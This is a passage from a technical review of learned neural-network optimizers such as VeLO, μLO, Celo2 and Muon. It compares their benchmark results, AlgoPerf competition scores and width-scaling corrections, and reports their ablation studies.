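| Adam, one fixed setting | 0.048 | 98.6% | 69.9% |
| NAdamW, one fixed setting | 0.048 | 98.7% | 71.4% |
| VeLO | 0.086 | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| VeLO short | 0.145 | 95.7% | 73.2% |
| Tuned baseline | 0.538 | 92.0% | 77.5% |

VeLO's training loss is far below the tuned baseline's but nearly twice Adam's, so either group could be right about training loss, depending on which baseline it used. Someone who wants an accurate classifier would choose the tuned baseline, which had the worst training loss in the table but the best validation accuracy, by more than four percentage points. Metz and colleagues had also found that VeLO did worse than tuned Adam on held-out data for this workload, so the two evaluations agree about held-out performance, which matters most to users.

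The tuned baseline did not have such an advantage everywhere. On fastMRI it scored 72.61% against VeLO's 72.67%, and on Criteo its validation loss was only slightly lower, at 0.1237 against 0.1240. On OGBG it scored 29.0% against VeLO's 27.4%, but two of its three runs were unstable. The 4.6-point gap on ImageNet is therefore evidence that tuning can matter a great deal, but not an estimate of what users would typically lose by choosing VeLO.

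The groups also measured success at different points in training. Metz and colleagues compared final losses, which VeLO was meta-trained to minimize. Measuring how long an optimizer takes to reach a target penalizes one that makes much of its progress late. On OGBG, VeLO took 71,649 steps to reach the training target and Adam took 47,419, but after 80,000 steps VeLO had the lower training loss, 0.0153 against 0.0165. The difference in measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because VeLO finished with a higher training loss than Adam on the other three workloads.

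OGBG was the only MLCommons workload on which Metz and colleagues found VeLO weaker than Adam, but the only one on which Rezk and colleagues found it stronger in final training loss. The difference in Adam's settings could explain this reversal too. The reversal also shows that a ranking on one workload is weak evidence about an optimizer in general, and Rezk and colleagues tested only four workloads, with three runs each.

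Rezk and colleagues suggested that VeLO did well on validation because it minimized the training loss less completely and so overfitted less. They thought the time limit added to this effect, since VeLO's steps were slower and it completed fewer of them. The ImageNet results fit the first part of this explanation but not the second, because VeLO still reached 72.9% validation accuracy, against 71.5% for NAdamW, when every optimizer ran for the same number of steps. Judged by validation accuracy, VeLO was a good choice among optimizers not tuned for the workload, even though it had not been meta-trained to improve it.

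### Learned optimizers in open competition

An open competition avoids some of these disputes, because entrants configure their own algorithms and the organizers run them. The organizers of the first AlgoPerf competition ran every entry on identical machines with eight GPUs, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. The competition used eight workloads, including Rezk and colleagues' four. It also used altered versions of six of the eight, for example with a different activation function, to discourage entrants from fitting their algorithms to the benchmark. This is especially useful for testing learned optimizers, which can overfit to the problems they were trained on.

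One learned optimizer took part. Abhinav Moudgil, who later led the work on Celo2, entered two versions of an optimizer called Sinv6 that he had meta-trained on small tasks. The second version expected 75% of the usual number of steps. In Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, the self-tuning scores were:

| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.85 |
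| NAdamW baseline | 0.82 |
| NAdamW, three settings tried in turn | 0.33 |
| Sinv6, 75% of steps | 0.14 |
| Sinv6 | 0.09 |
| AdamG | 0.00 |

The winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, averages the network's weights over training instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule, so it doesn't need a planned run length.

The better version of Sinv6 earned credit on fastMRI, translation and one of the speech models, where it took 2.0 to 3.4 times as long as the NAdamW baseline. It also reached the OGBG target, but got no credit because it took more than four times as long as the fastest entry. The Criteo run failed with an error before the first evaluation. This version missed the targets for the vision transformer and the second speech model, and no self-tuning entry reached the ResNet-50 target.

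This version took about 2.6 times as long as the baseline on average across all eight workloads, even counting every missed target as reached at the time limit. The competition timed whole runs, so its scores don't separate the effect of slow steps from that of poor updates. Either way, an optimizer meta-trained on small tasks was far from competitive on realistic ones.

Nobody entered VeLO itself. Janson and Thérien (2026) call it the best-performing publicly available learned optimizer but say researchers seldom use it. The amount of computation that testing requires also helps explain why independent evaluations are rare. Kasimbeg and colleagues needed an average of 1,847 hours on an eight-GPU machine, or nearly 15,000 GPU-hours, to score one self-tuning entry.

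In the next set of AlgoPerf results, from October 2026, none of the 13 self-tuning entries used a neural network as its update rule. The closest to a learned optimizer was Lion, which uses a formula discovered by automated search and came 11th. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW won again, reaching six of the nine targets.

Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of several optimizers on all nine workloads, then compared the best single setting for all workloads with the best setting for each one. With a single setting, NAdamW kept about 66% of the average speed that separate tuning gave it, and Muon kept 47%. An optimizer that adapted to each workload without tuning could recover much of the difference. VeLO's designers aimed for this, but no learned optimizer has yet achieved it in AlgoPerf.

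## Making a learned optimizer transfer to wider networks

VeLO performed worse than hand-designed optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters. Larger models usually have wider layers (more units per layer), and a step size that works in a narrow layer can be far too large in a wide one. People who use Adam can choose a new learning rate for each model size. VeLO and small_fc_lopt set their own step sizes, so they have to adjust them correctly even at widths not used in meta-training.

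In *μLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026) derived how each optimizer's steps should depend on width and built that dependence into the update, rather than leaving the adjustment to meta-training. They then meta-trained both designs again on small networks.

### Why wide layers need smaller steps

In a simplified two-layer network, the first layer computes n hidden values from the input, each either +1 or −1. The second layer multiplies each value by a weight and adds the n products to give the output. Under standard scaling, the starting weights are random with a typical size of 1/√n. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output starts with a typical size of 1 at any width.

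Suppose the output is too low, and the optimizer moves every weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises it. With its default learning rate, Adam's first step does exactly this. Each product rises by 0.001, and these changes do not cancel:

| | Width 100 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical starting weight | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Typical starting output | 1 | 1 |
| Change in each weight | 0.001 | 0.001 |
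| Change in the output | 0.1 | 10 |

The step makes a modest correction to the narrow network's output but changes the wide network's output by ten times its original size. Hidden layers have the same problem because each unit also sums n products.

small_fc_lopt has no way to detect this. The rescaling of its features removes any difference in the typical size of weights or gradients between narrow and wide layers, and none of its other inputs gives the width. It therefore takes steps of about the same size in both. Meta-training on several widths can only produce a compromise between them.

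### The correction for width

The maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of rules for how a network's starting weights and updates should depend on its width. Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed it in 2021. Later work used it to tune Adam's settings on a narrow network and reuse them on a wider one.

μP has three requirements. The values inside the network must keep the same typical size at every width, the output must not grow with width, and every layer must learn as fast as it can without diverging. The last requirement explains the word "maximal". Tiny steps everywhere would also prevent divergence, but some layers of a very wide network would then barely learn.

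To apply μP to small_fc_lopt, Thérien and colleagues first worked out how the optimizer's output depends on network width. Under μP, the gradients in a hidden layer shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the width. Dividing the gradient-based features by their root mean square cancels this factor, and the features that encode the step number do not depend on width. The optimizer therefore proposes steps of about the same size at every width.

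If every weight into a hidden unit moves by a step of size u, the unit's sum can change by about n·u. Dividing the step by n keeps the change at about u:

w ← w − (1/n)·0.001·d·exp(0.001·m)

If the optimizer outputs a step of 0.1, each weight moves by 0.001 at width 100 and by 0.00001 at width 10,000. The sum changes by 0.1 in both cases.

Input and output layers need different treatment. Each unit in the input layer adds up a fixed number of products, such as 3,072 for a 32×32 color image, so its updates need no correction. In the output layer, the division by n applies to the layer's output instead of its updates:

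| Layer | Variance of starting weights | Layer's output multiplied by | Update multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1/(number of inputs) | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1 | 1/n |
| Output | 1 | 1/n | 1 |

With these rules, the network's starting output has a typical size of 1/√n, which approaches zero as the network gets wider. In their experiments, Thérien and colleagues started the output weights at zero. They therefore had to stop VeLO from multiplying each step by the size of the tensor's weights, since that would keep a tensor that starts at zero from ever changing.

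The derivation assumes that the changes in a unit's n products add up, as they do in the two-layer example. If the changes had random signs, their sum would grow only with √n, and dividing by n would make the steps too small. In the first version of the paper, from 2024, Thérien and colleagues called their rules "necessary" for μP, based on a simplified analysis of the first training step. In the latest version, they state the assumption explicitly and claim only that the rules are sufficient.

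The argument is weaker for VeLO because some inputs to its LSTM vary with width. The proof relies on VeLO clipping these inputs to a fixed range. Clipping keeps them bounded, but they can still differ between widths of 1,000 and 8,000.

Thérien and colleagues also checked the prediction directly by measuring how much the values inside a network changed during the first 500 steps of training. Under μP, the changes were similar in size at all widths. Under standard scaling, the changes became very large in the wider networks, immediately with Adam and after a delay with the learned optimizers.

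### Meta-training on three small networks

All the meta-training tasks involved classifying ImageNet images, shrunk to 32×32 pixels, with a three-layer fully connected network. The tasks differed only in the network's width, which was 128, 512 or 1,024 units. Inner runs lasted at most 1,000 steps.

Thérien and colleagues' μLO is a 32-unit version of small_fc_lopt with the μP rules. They meta-trained it for 5,000 outer updates, using PES with 50-step segments and eight perturbations per task. That comes to about 6 million inner steps, or 12 million if each perturbation required a pair of runs. Meta-training took 103 hours on a single A6000 GPU. μVeLO, the version with VeLO's architecture, took 250 hours.

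For comparison, they meta-trained both architectures under standard scaling on the same three tasks with the same compute. They also tuned two hand-designed optimizers, AdamW under standard scaling and Adam under μP (μAdam). They tried more than 500 settings for each optimizer on each test problem, training for 1,000 steps at a width of 1,024.

This tuning took about as long as meta-training. According to the paper's appendix, the searches over five test problems took 99 GPU-hours for AdamW and 136 for μAdam. Few people would try 500 settings, so the comparison makes the learned optimizer look somewhat better than it would in practice. But a meta-training run of this size could save as much compute as it used after a handful of problems, if the optimizer works on them.

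### Results on wider networks

The main tests used five problems. Three were image classification with fully connected networks, on ImageNet at two resolutions and on CIFAR-10. The other two were image classification with a vision transformer and language modeling with a transformer. Widths went up to 8,192 for the fully connected networks (eight times the largest width in meta-training) and 3,072 for the transformers (three times). Every run lasted 5,000 steps.

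Under standard scaling, small_fc_lopt diverged at widths above 2,048 even on the dataset it was meta-trained on. On the larger ImageNet images, it diverged at a width of 512, which was one of its meta-training widths. The version with VeLO's architecture stopped improving beyond a width of 1,024 on those images, and on CIFAR-10 it diverged even in narrow networks. With μP, both designs reached lower losses on all three datasets as the networks got wider.

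Thérien and colleagues ranked the six optimizers by training loss on each problem, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks over the five problems:

| Optimizer | Width 2,048, 1,000 steps | Width 2,048, 5,000 steps | Largest width, 1,000 steps | Largest width, 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μLO | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| μVeLO | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| μAdam, tuned | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
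| AdamW, tuned | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| small_fc_lopt, standard scaling | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| VeLO architecture, standard scaling | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The published ranks for intermediate widths add up to 18.8, but six ranks without ties add up to 21, so some results may be missing.

μLO and μVeLO have the best average ranks, although the hand-designed optimizers were tuned on each problem and the learned ones were not. However, three of the five problems involve the same kind of network as meta-training. At the largest widths, the learned optimizers clearly beat both hand-designed ones on the two ImageNet problems with fully connected networks. On CIFAR-10 they matched the better of the two, and on the transformers they ranged from slightly behind the best hand-designed optimizer to ahead of it.

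AdamW probably drops from 2.6 to 3.8 because it was tuned at a width of 1,024. Thérien and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the compute to tune it separately at every width, but a user with one important model might tune it for that model's width. All of these results are for training loss, not accuracy on new data.

Width is also only one part of model size. Thérien and colleagues point out that language models with 8 billion parameters typically have a width of 4,096. Their widest transformer had only three layers and about 340 million parameters, not counting its word vectors.

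### Deeper networks and longer runs

μP makes no promises about depth or run length, but both improved. Thérien and colleagues increased the number of layers from 3 to 16, at a width of 1,024. μLO and μVeLO trained all three kinds of network stably. Under standard scaling, small_fc_lopt diverged immediately on the deep fully connected network, and the VeLO architecture diverged on both transformers.

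They then trained three-layer networks for 25,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in meta-training. The loss kept falling with μLO and μVeLO. The better of the two standard-scaling optimizers made no progress on the vision transformer, became unstable on the language model, and diverged after 8,000 steps on the fully connected network. These runs were still far shorter than the 150,000 steps over which VeLO kept its lead on one small model.

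Thérien and colleagues suspect that μP helps in both cases by keeping the values inside the network stable. Under standard scaling, the first layer's values grew rapidly in networks with 8 or 16 layers. In the long training run on the fully connected network, the outputs jumped in size around step 13,000. The researchers could not tell whether stability caused the better results.

Other rules may work even better than μP. Thérien and colleagues see promise in CompleteP, a 2025 proposal designed to transfer settings across depth as well as width. They also cite a 2024 study in which standard scaling with a separate learning rate for each layer did better than μP. They consider the best set of rules for meta-training an open question.

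### The comparison with VeLO

In the abstract of the 2024 version of their paper, Thérien and colleagues claimed that μLO "matches or exceeds" the original VeLO on wide networks, after 103 GPU-hours of meta-training compared with VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months. They softened this to "often" in a later version and dropped the claim from the abstract of the 2026 version, where the main experiments instead use the VeLO architecture with matched compute.

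The results support the more cautious wording. μLO and μVeLO beat the original VeLO on fully connected networks of width 8,192, but VeLO beat both on a language model of width 3,072. In their conference slides, Thérien and colleagues say that μLO and μVeLO win on the kind of task they were meta-trained on, while VeLO wins on other tasks.

VeLO's meta-training included every kind of task in the tests, but not every size, which weakens the researchers' argument that the comparison favors VeLO. The fully connected networks in VeLO's meta-training had at most 128 units per layer. The test width of 8,192 was 64 times that maximum, compared with 8 times the maximum for μLO. On fully connected networks that wide, μLO benefited from both the width correction and more relevant meta-training.

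The language-model result suggests that μP is not a substitute for varied meta-training tasks. μP corrects for width but gives the optimizer no information about attention layers or text, and μLO was meta-trained on only one kind of image classifier. Thérien and colleagues ask whether a broader set of meta-training tasks would close the gap, but have not tested this.

### What was learned and what people supplied

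The experiments nearly separate the contribution of μP from that of meta-training. Meta-training on three widths without μP produced optimizers that stalled or diverged on wide networks. The same meta-training with μP, using the same compute, produced optimizers that worked. The ability to train wide networks therefore came mainly from μP, a theory developed by people.

μAdam follows the same theory, so comparing it with μLO gives an idea of what meta-training added. At the largest widths, μLO's average rank was 1.6 after 5,000 steps, against 2.6 for μAdam. After 1,000 steps, the gap was only 0.2. Ranks do not measure how large the differences in loss were, but they suggest that the learned rule offered a real improvement over tuned Adam, mostly on tasks similar to meta-training.

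μP was not enough by itself to make transfer perfect either. Thérien and colleagues also meta-trained a version of μLO only on networks of width 128, which took 8 hours. It did worse than the three-width version on wide networks and in runs of 5,000 steps. But the three-width version also had far more compute, so the experiment does not show how much of its advantage came from training on several widths.

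Meta-training could in principle learn the division by n if the optimizer had the layer's width as an input. It would have to learn the pattern from a few small widths and generalize correctly to much larger ones, whereas the derivation covers all widths. The derivation also depends on human design, since it works only because Metz and colleagues chose to rescale small_fc_lopt's features. Moudgil and colleagues went further with Celo2 by also normalizing the update.

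## Meta-training in hours instead of months

Meta-training μLO took 103 hours on one GPU, and the resulting optimizer worked best on networks like those it had trained on. Other researchers have meta-trained optimizers in 24 hours, in 4.5 hours and in less than one hour, and have tested them on language models, image classifiers and Atari games. They saved much of the compute by giving the outer loop less to learn. VeLO's outer loop had to learn a complete optimizer that set its own step sizes and needed little from the user beyond the run length. The optimizers with shorter meta-training use hand-designed components for part of that job.

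### Celo

In *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) meta-trained an optimizer called Celo in 24 GPU-hours. VeLO's meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million chip-hours, which is roughly 120,000 times as many.

Celo has two learned parts. A small network like small_fc_lopt proposes a change to each weight. An LSTM uses features that track the loss and training progress to output a single positive number, which multiplies every proposed change. Celo's LSTM therefore acts as a learned learning-rate schedule for the whole network, whereas VeLO's can give each tensor a new update rule at every step.

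The researchers first meta-trained the update rule, then froze it and meta-trained the LSTM. Training both together worked less well on new tasks, apparently because the optimizer overfitted to the few tasks it was meta-trained on.

Only four of those tasks existed, and all of them trained small fully connected networks to classify 8×8-pixel images. To add variety, Moudgil and colleagues rescaled the weights by a random factor, as the VeLO team had done, but used one factor for the whole network in each run. They showed the effect by training a CIFAR-10 network with Adam at a fixed learning rate, using six factors between 0.001 and 100. All six versions computed the same function at the start, but their loss curves differed greatly.

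To compare optimizers across tasks, Moudgil and colleagues divided the final loss of the best Adam run by the final loss of the optimizer under test. If Adam reaches 0.6 and the other optimizer reaches 0.5, the score is 1.2. They took the interquartile mean of the scores, which drops the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. For scores of 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 9.0, the ordinary mean is 2.0 and the interquartile mean is 1.15. This prevents one extreme score from deciding the comparison, but it also hides failures. The result would still be 1.15 if the run that scored 0.2 had diverged. Failures matter a great deal in an optimizer meant to be used without tuning, which is one reason the VeLO team tracked the 10th percentile instead.

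Celo outperformed 15 hand-designed optimizers on a set of 17 tasks. The original VeLO did better still, scoring 1.41 to Celo's 1.20, where 1 means equal to tuned Adam, but its meta-training had included tasks of this kind. Celo achieved about half of VeLO's advantage over Adam with a tiny fraction of the chip time. The paper also reports that Celo outperforms VeLO, but given these scores, that must refer to VeLO's design meta-trained with much less compute.

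Celo was unstable on the larger MLCommons workloads. In the paper on its successor, Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues attributed Celo's failure on large tasks to its learned schedule, so Celo2 does not learn the schedule.

### Muon and orthogonalization

Celo2 also borrows a step from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Muon* for the weight matrices inside a network. Like gradient descent with momentum, Muon keeps a running average of past gradients. For a weight matrix, this average is also a matrix, and it usually acts much more strongly in some directions than in others, as measured by its singular values.

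Suppose a momentum matrix has singular values of 100 and 1. A step along it would change the layer's behavior 100 times as much in the first direction as in the second. Muon orthogonalizes the momentum, which keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal. This lets the network learn from the weaker direction too. If the momentum is U·S·Vᵀ, with the singular values in S, Muon replaces it with approximately U·Vᵀ.

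Computing U and V exactly is slow, so Muon uses an approximation called Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) gives the details. Muon divides the matrix by its overall size, then repeats this update five times:

X ← 3.4445·X − 4.7750·(X·Xᵀ)·X + 2.0315·(X·Xᵀ)²·X

Each singular value x becomes 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. For the matrix above, the two values change as follows:

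| | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 1 |
| After dividing by overall size | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| After iteration 1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| After iteration 2 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| After iteration 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| After iteration 4 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| After iteration 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The values end up equal, though not at exactly 1. However, *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) points out that five iterations are too few for very weak directions. A direction that started 10,000 times weaker than the strongest would reach only about 0.05.

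Orthogonalization makes sense only for matrices, so Muon's users generally train biases and other one-dimensional parameters with Adam. They usually also use Adam for a language model's table of word vectors and its output layer.

Jordan and colleagues reported that Muon was over 30% more sample-efficient than AdamW, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* cites a 2025 result that it doubled compute efficiency on language models. Developers now use Muon at large scale, including to train the 80-billion-parameter language model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). That model's developers had to gather each matrix onto one GPU before orthogonalizing it, because the pieces cannot be orthogonalized separately. Overlapping this communication with the computation roughly halved the optimizer step's duration.

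### Celo2 step by step

One Celo2 update to a weight matrix has six steps:

1. Limit each gradient entry to between −1,000 and 1,000, then update the same kinds of running averages that small_fc_lopt keeps.
2. Build the input features for each weight and rescale them, also as in small_fc_lopt.
3. Run the learned network, which has two hidden layers of eight units and outputs one number per weight. Together these numbers form a matrix, Δ.
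4. Orthogonalize Δ, using the same five iterations as Muon.
5. Divide Δ by its root mean square.
6. Change the weights by w ← w − η·Δ − η·λ·w.

The user chooses the learning rate η, its schedule and the weight decay λ. Everything the outer loop learned is in step 3.

The learned network is a trimmed version of small_fc_lopt. Moudgil and colleagues removed the eleven features that encode the step number, so the network has no direct measure of how long training has run. They also removed the second output, which set the magnitude of each change.

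Step 5, which normalizes the network's outputs, is the main addition. Earlier optimizers of this type normalized only the inputs. With normalized outputs, the network controls only the signs and relative sizes of the changes within a tensor, so huge outputs on an unfamiliar model can't make training diverge.

Orthogonalization narrows the network's role further by discarding most of the information in Δ's singular values, so the network mainly determines the update's directions, not how large it is in each. This makes the learned rule safer to use on unfamiliar tasks but leaves it less room to improve on hand-designed rules.

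Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 on Celo's four tasks in 4.5 hours on one L40S GPU. They used persistent evolution strategies with 50-step segments and sampled run lengths between 100 and 2,000 steps. Each of the 100,000 outer updates ran eight tasks in parallel for one segment, for a total of 40 million inner steps, or 80 million if each perturbation required a pair of runs. VeLO's meta-training took about 650,000 times as much chip time, though on different chips.

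### Which choices mattered

To see which choices mattered, Moudgil and colleagues changed them one at a time. They used Celo2-base, a version without orthogonalization in which the learned rule updates every parameter. They scored each variant by its validation loss on a 30-million-parameter language model, after tuning the learning rate:

| Variant | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Celo2-base | 3.812 |
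| No task augmentation | 4.417 |
| No output normalization | 3.961 |
| Output normalization only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Outputs clipped instead of normalized | 4.084 |
| 4 hidden units per layer | 4.128 |
| 16 hidden units per layer | 3.857 |
| 32 hidden units per layer | 3.869 |
| Separate magnitude output restored | 3.900 |
| Decay of 0.999 for the squared-gradient average, instead of 0.95 | 3.893 |

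Task augmentation had the largest effect. Without it, the language model assigned about 45% less probability to the correct next token (geometric mean). The rescaling takes almost no extra compute, and Moudgil and colleagues found that it let the learned rule work at higher learning rates.

Output normalization helped only when it was also part of meta-training. Adding it afterward to a network that had learned to control its own step sizes made results slightly worse. Orthogonalization also worked better when included in meta-training, but adding it to an already meta-trained Celo2-base still improved results on a 124-million-parameter language model. Using Adam for one-dimensional parameters improved results further.

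The smaller differences are harder to interpret because the table gives only one loss per variant. Metz and colleagues had found in *Practical tradeoffs* that optimizers of the same design could transfer very differently depending on their random starting weights, so chance could explain why eight hidden units beat both four and sixteen.

The outer loop trained Celo2's weights only on images, but the researchers compared designs by how well each one trained a 30-million-parameter language model. That model was in effect a validation task, and the larger language models in the main tests resemble it closely, so the ImageNet and Atari tests are cleaner evidence of transfer to new domains.

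### Tests on large models

Moudgil and colleagues tested Celo2 on language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The largest is about a million times the size of the networks used in meta-training. Celo2 was stable on all three and reached a lower loss than AdamW and VeLO.

On ImageNet, they trained a vision transformer for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as the longest meta-training run. Celo2 beat AdamW and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. But all the optimizers began to overfit at about 66% validation accuracy, so part of Celo2's lead was a better fit to the training images. Huang and colleagues later ran ImageNet tests with data augmentation tuned for each optimizer, and Celo2 still matched or beat AdamW on validation accuracy.

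The Atari tests used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm with which VeLO had failed to train a simulated robot. Celo2, though meta-trained only on image classification, performed about as well as AdamW over 10 million time steps each of Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders. VeLO stagnated at much lower scores. The policy networks had just two hidden layers of 64 units, so the tests covered a new kind of problem but not large networks.

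The comparison is between a tuned Celo2 and an untuned VeLO. VeLO got one run per task with no tuning, as its designers intended. For language models, the researchers tried Celo2 with up to 21 combinations of seven learning rates and three weight decay values.

The AdamW baseline was tuned more, including 13 learning rates from earlier work on the smallest language model. Two details may still have held it back. Moudgil and colleagues ran AdamW with a decay of 0.999 for the squared-gradient average, while Celo2 uses 0.95, which they call the standard choice in recent language-model work. In all three Atari games, AdamW's best learning rate was the highest they tried, so a higher one might have done better. They note, though, that their AdamW scores closely matched published ones.

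In these experiments, a training step took as long with Celo2-base as with Adam. A step with the full Celo2 took 1.3 times as long because of orthogonalization, so Celo2 saves time only if it needs over 23% fewer steps than Adam. Better software might reduce the overhead, since Jordan and colleagues put Muon's at less than 3%.

### What the user still supplies

The learning rate that worked best with Celo2 varied widely between tasks:

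| Task | Celo2 | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 30M | 0.000464 | 0.01976 |
| Language model, 124M | 0.0002 | 0.0048 |
| Language model, 1.3B | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.000046 | 0.0001 |
| Freeway | 0.000215 | 0.001 |
| Space Invaders | 0.000464 | 0.001 |
| Asterix | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Celo2's rates span a factor of 23, compared with nearly 200 for AdamW. But using the smallest language model's best rate on the largest would still make the steps more than 20 times too big. The models' width grew only about fivefold, so by the argument behind μP, width can account for at most a fivefold reduction in the best rate.

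Tuning at full size takes a lot of compute. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 13 billion tokens, which takes roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 100 hours on a TPU v4 running at peak speed. That is over 20 times as long as all of Celo2's meta-training. The need for tuning is a disadvantage for Celo2 relative to VeLO, whose 4,000 TPU-months went partly toward making such tuning unnecessary, but not relative to AdamW, which also needs it.

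*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, by Choi, Maulana and Jung, gives some idea of how Celo2 performs without tuning for each task. This outside test compared learned optimizers with Adam at its default settings on 12 small tasks. On language tasks, they ran Celo2 at the learning rate recommended for the 30-million-parameter model, and on the others at a constant 0.001. On average, Celo2 did 6.0% worse than Adam, while VeLO did 4.5% better. Celo2 beat Adam on six of the nine graph-network tasks and lost on the other three, with a slightly higher average accuracy across the nine. It did far worse than Adam on a small BERT model (a loss of 5.16 against 3.78) and on a vision transformer (an accuracy of 15.9% against 25.4%).

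This test put Celo2 at a disadvantage. Its learning rate of 0.001 was the highest in Moudgil and colleagues' own sweep, and they had found that it underperformed. A schedule would probably have helped on the vision transformer, and all the models were small, which suits VeLO. The test still shows that how well the learned rule transfers depends on a learning rate and schedule that suit the new task.

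The main experiments used a hand-designed schedule, usually a short warmup followed by a cosine decay. In the language models, Adam also trained the word vectors, which make up about 65% of the parameters in the smallest model, 31% in the middle one and 8% in the largest, calculated from the published dimensions. The learned optimizer therefore did not update most of the smallest model's weights in the main comparison, although Celo2-base updated all of them in the ablations.

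### The comparison with Muon

Celo2 shares so much with Muon that comparing them directly can nearly isolate the effect of the learned part. In an appendix, Moudgil and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter language model with a version of Muon that also normalizes its updates, then multiplies them by 0.2 to make them about the same size as Adam's. PyTorch's implementation of Muon offers this scaling as an option so that users can keep learning rates already tuned for AdamW.

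The researchers also ran a variant of Celo2 with the same factor of 0.2. The only remaining difference in the update rule was the matrix each optimizer orthogonalized: momentum for Muon, and the learned network's output for Celo2. The final validation losses were:

| Optimizer | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Celo2 with the 0.2 factor | 3.35588 |
| Muon | 3.35636 |
| Celo2, default | 3.36785 |

Replacing momentum with the learned network lowered the loss by 0.0005, so the model gave the correct next token about 0.05% more probability. In *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?*, Huang (2026) at NVIDIA treated a difference of about 0.001 between two versions of Muon as a tie. Moudgil and colleagues also tested learning rates at least a factor of two apart, so a finer search could easily reverse the ranking.

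The 0.2 factor, a constant borrowed from hand-designed optimizers, lowered Celo2's loss by 0.012, about 25 times as much, so it mattered far more to the final result than the learned network did. Because the researchers retuned the learning rate in each case, the benefit probably comes from a better balance between the steps for weight matrices and Adam's steps for the word vectors.

The learned network does contribute something. *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (2026) reports that Muon does clearly worse when it orthogonalizes raw gradients without momentum, and Celo2's network replaced momentum on a language model and worked as well, after meta-training only on tiny images. Both versions of Celo2 also had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run, which could matter to someone who plans to stop early. But three of the network's inputs are momentum averages, and it may have learned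 something close to combining them. It also needs four stored numbers per weight, compared with one for Muon.

Better meta-training may give the learned part a larger advantage. When meta-trained with Huang and colleagues' ELO method, Celo2 beat Muon on the two smaller language models but not on the one with 1.3 billion parameters.

Much of Celo2's improvement over AdamW on language models therefore probably comes from components it shares with Muon. Moudgil and colleagues' main claim, that a rule meta-trained for a few hours can train a billion-parameter model, still holds. But the rule works within a hand-designed framework that already trains such models well with ordinary momentum.

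### Recombining past gradients

The optimizer that Choi, Maulana and Jung introduced in October 2026 takes less than an hour to meta-train and has no learning rate to tune. It divides a model's weights into groups of at most 256 and stores several averages of each group's past gradients. Unlike Adam's running averages, these cover separate stretches of time. The first holds the latest gradient, the second averages up to two gradients from just before it, the third up to four from before that, and so on. Six averages cover 63 steps, and 18 are enough for 250,000.

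At each step, a small transformer takes in summary statistics for a group of weights and their stored averages. It gives each average a share, with the shares adding up to 1, and outputs a scale between 0 and 2 for the whole group. Suppose a weight has stored averages of 0.04, 0.02 and −0.01, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the scale is 0.75. The weighted average is 0.024, so the weight falls by 0.75 × 0.024 = 0.018.

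This resembles gradient descent with momentum, which also moves along a weighted average of past gradients but uses fixed weights. The learned shares can change at every step and differ between groups. Choi and colleagues switched to equal shares early in the training of a small image classifier, which raised the accumulated training loss by about 17%. On a vision transformer with the scale fixed at 1, all three runs with learned shares finished, while all three with equal shares diverged.

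Meta-training used four image and synthetic-data classifiers with between 2,142 and 8,450 parameters. Each inner run lasted 160 steps, and meta-training took 64 outer updates and 0.87 hours on a B200 GPU. The transformer has 37,389 meta-parameters, enough to make evolution strategies very noisy, so the researchers backpropagated through 20 steps at a time instead. The design probably also shortened meta-training. Because the scale starts at 1 and the update is always a weighted average of real gradients, even the untrained optimizer performs a form of gradient descent.

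Across the same 12 tasks on which Celo2 had performed poorly, this optimizer did 5.3% better than default Adam on average, compared with 2.9% for tuned Adam and 3.7% for tuned momentum. Nine of the tasks, however, involved training graph networks on only 60 to 140 labeled examples each. On those, the learned optimizer averaged 76.4% accuracy and tuned momentum 76.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Its clearest advantage on these nine tasks was that it matched tuned momentum without any tuning. On the vision transformer, VeLO and tuned AdamW both reached higher accuracy than this optimizer.

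Choi and colleagues got their best language-model results by using Adam to train the word vectors and output layer. On BERT-Tiny, this lowered the loss from 3.755 to 3.462, compared with 3.781 when Adam trained everything. The model's two transformer layers contain only about 0.4 million of its 4.4 million parameters, so Adam was training roughly nine-tenths of the model. Using the learned rule on the remaining tenth produced a notable gain, but that is not evidence that the rule can train a whole language model better than Adam.

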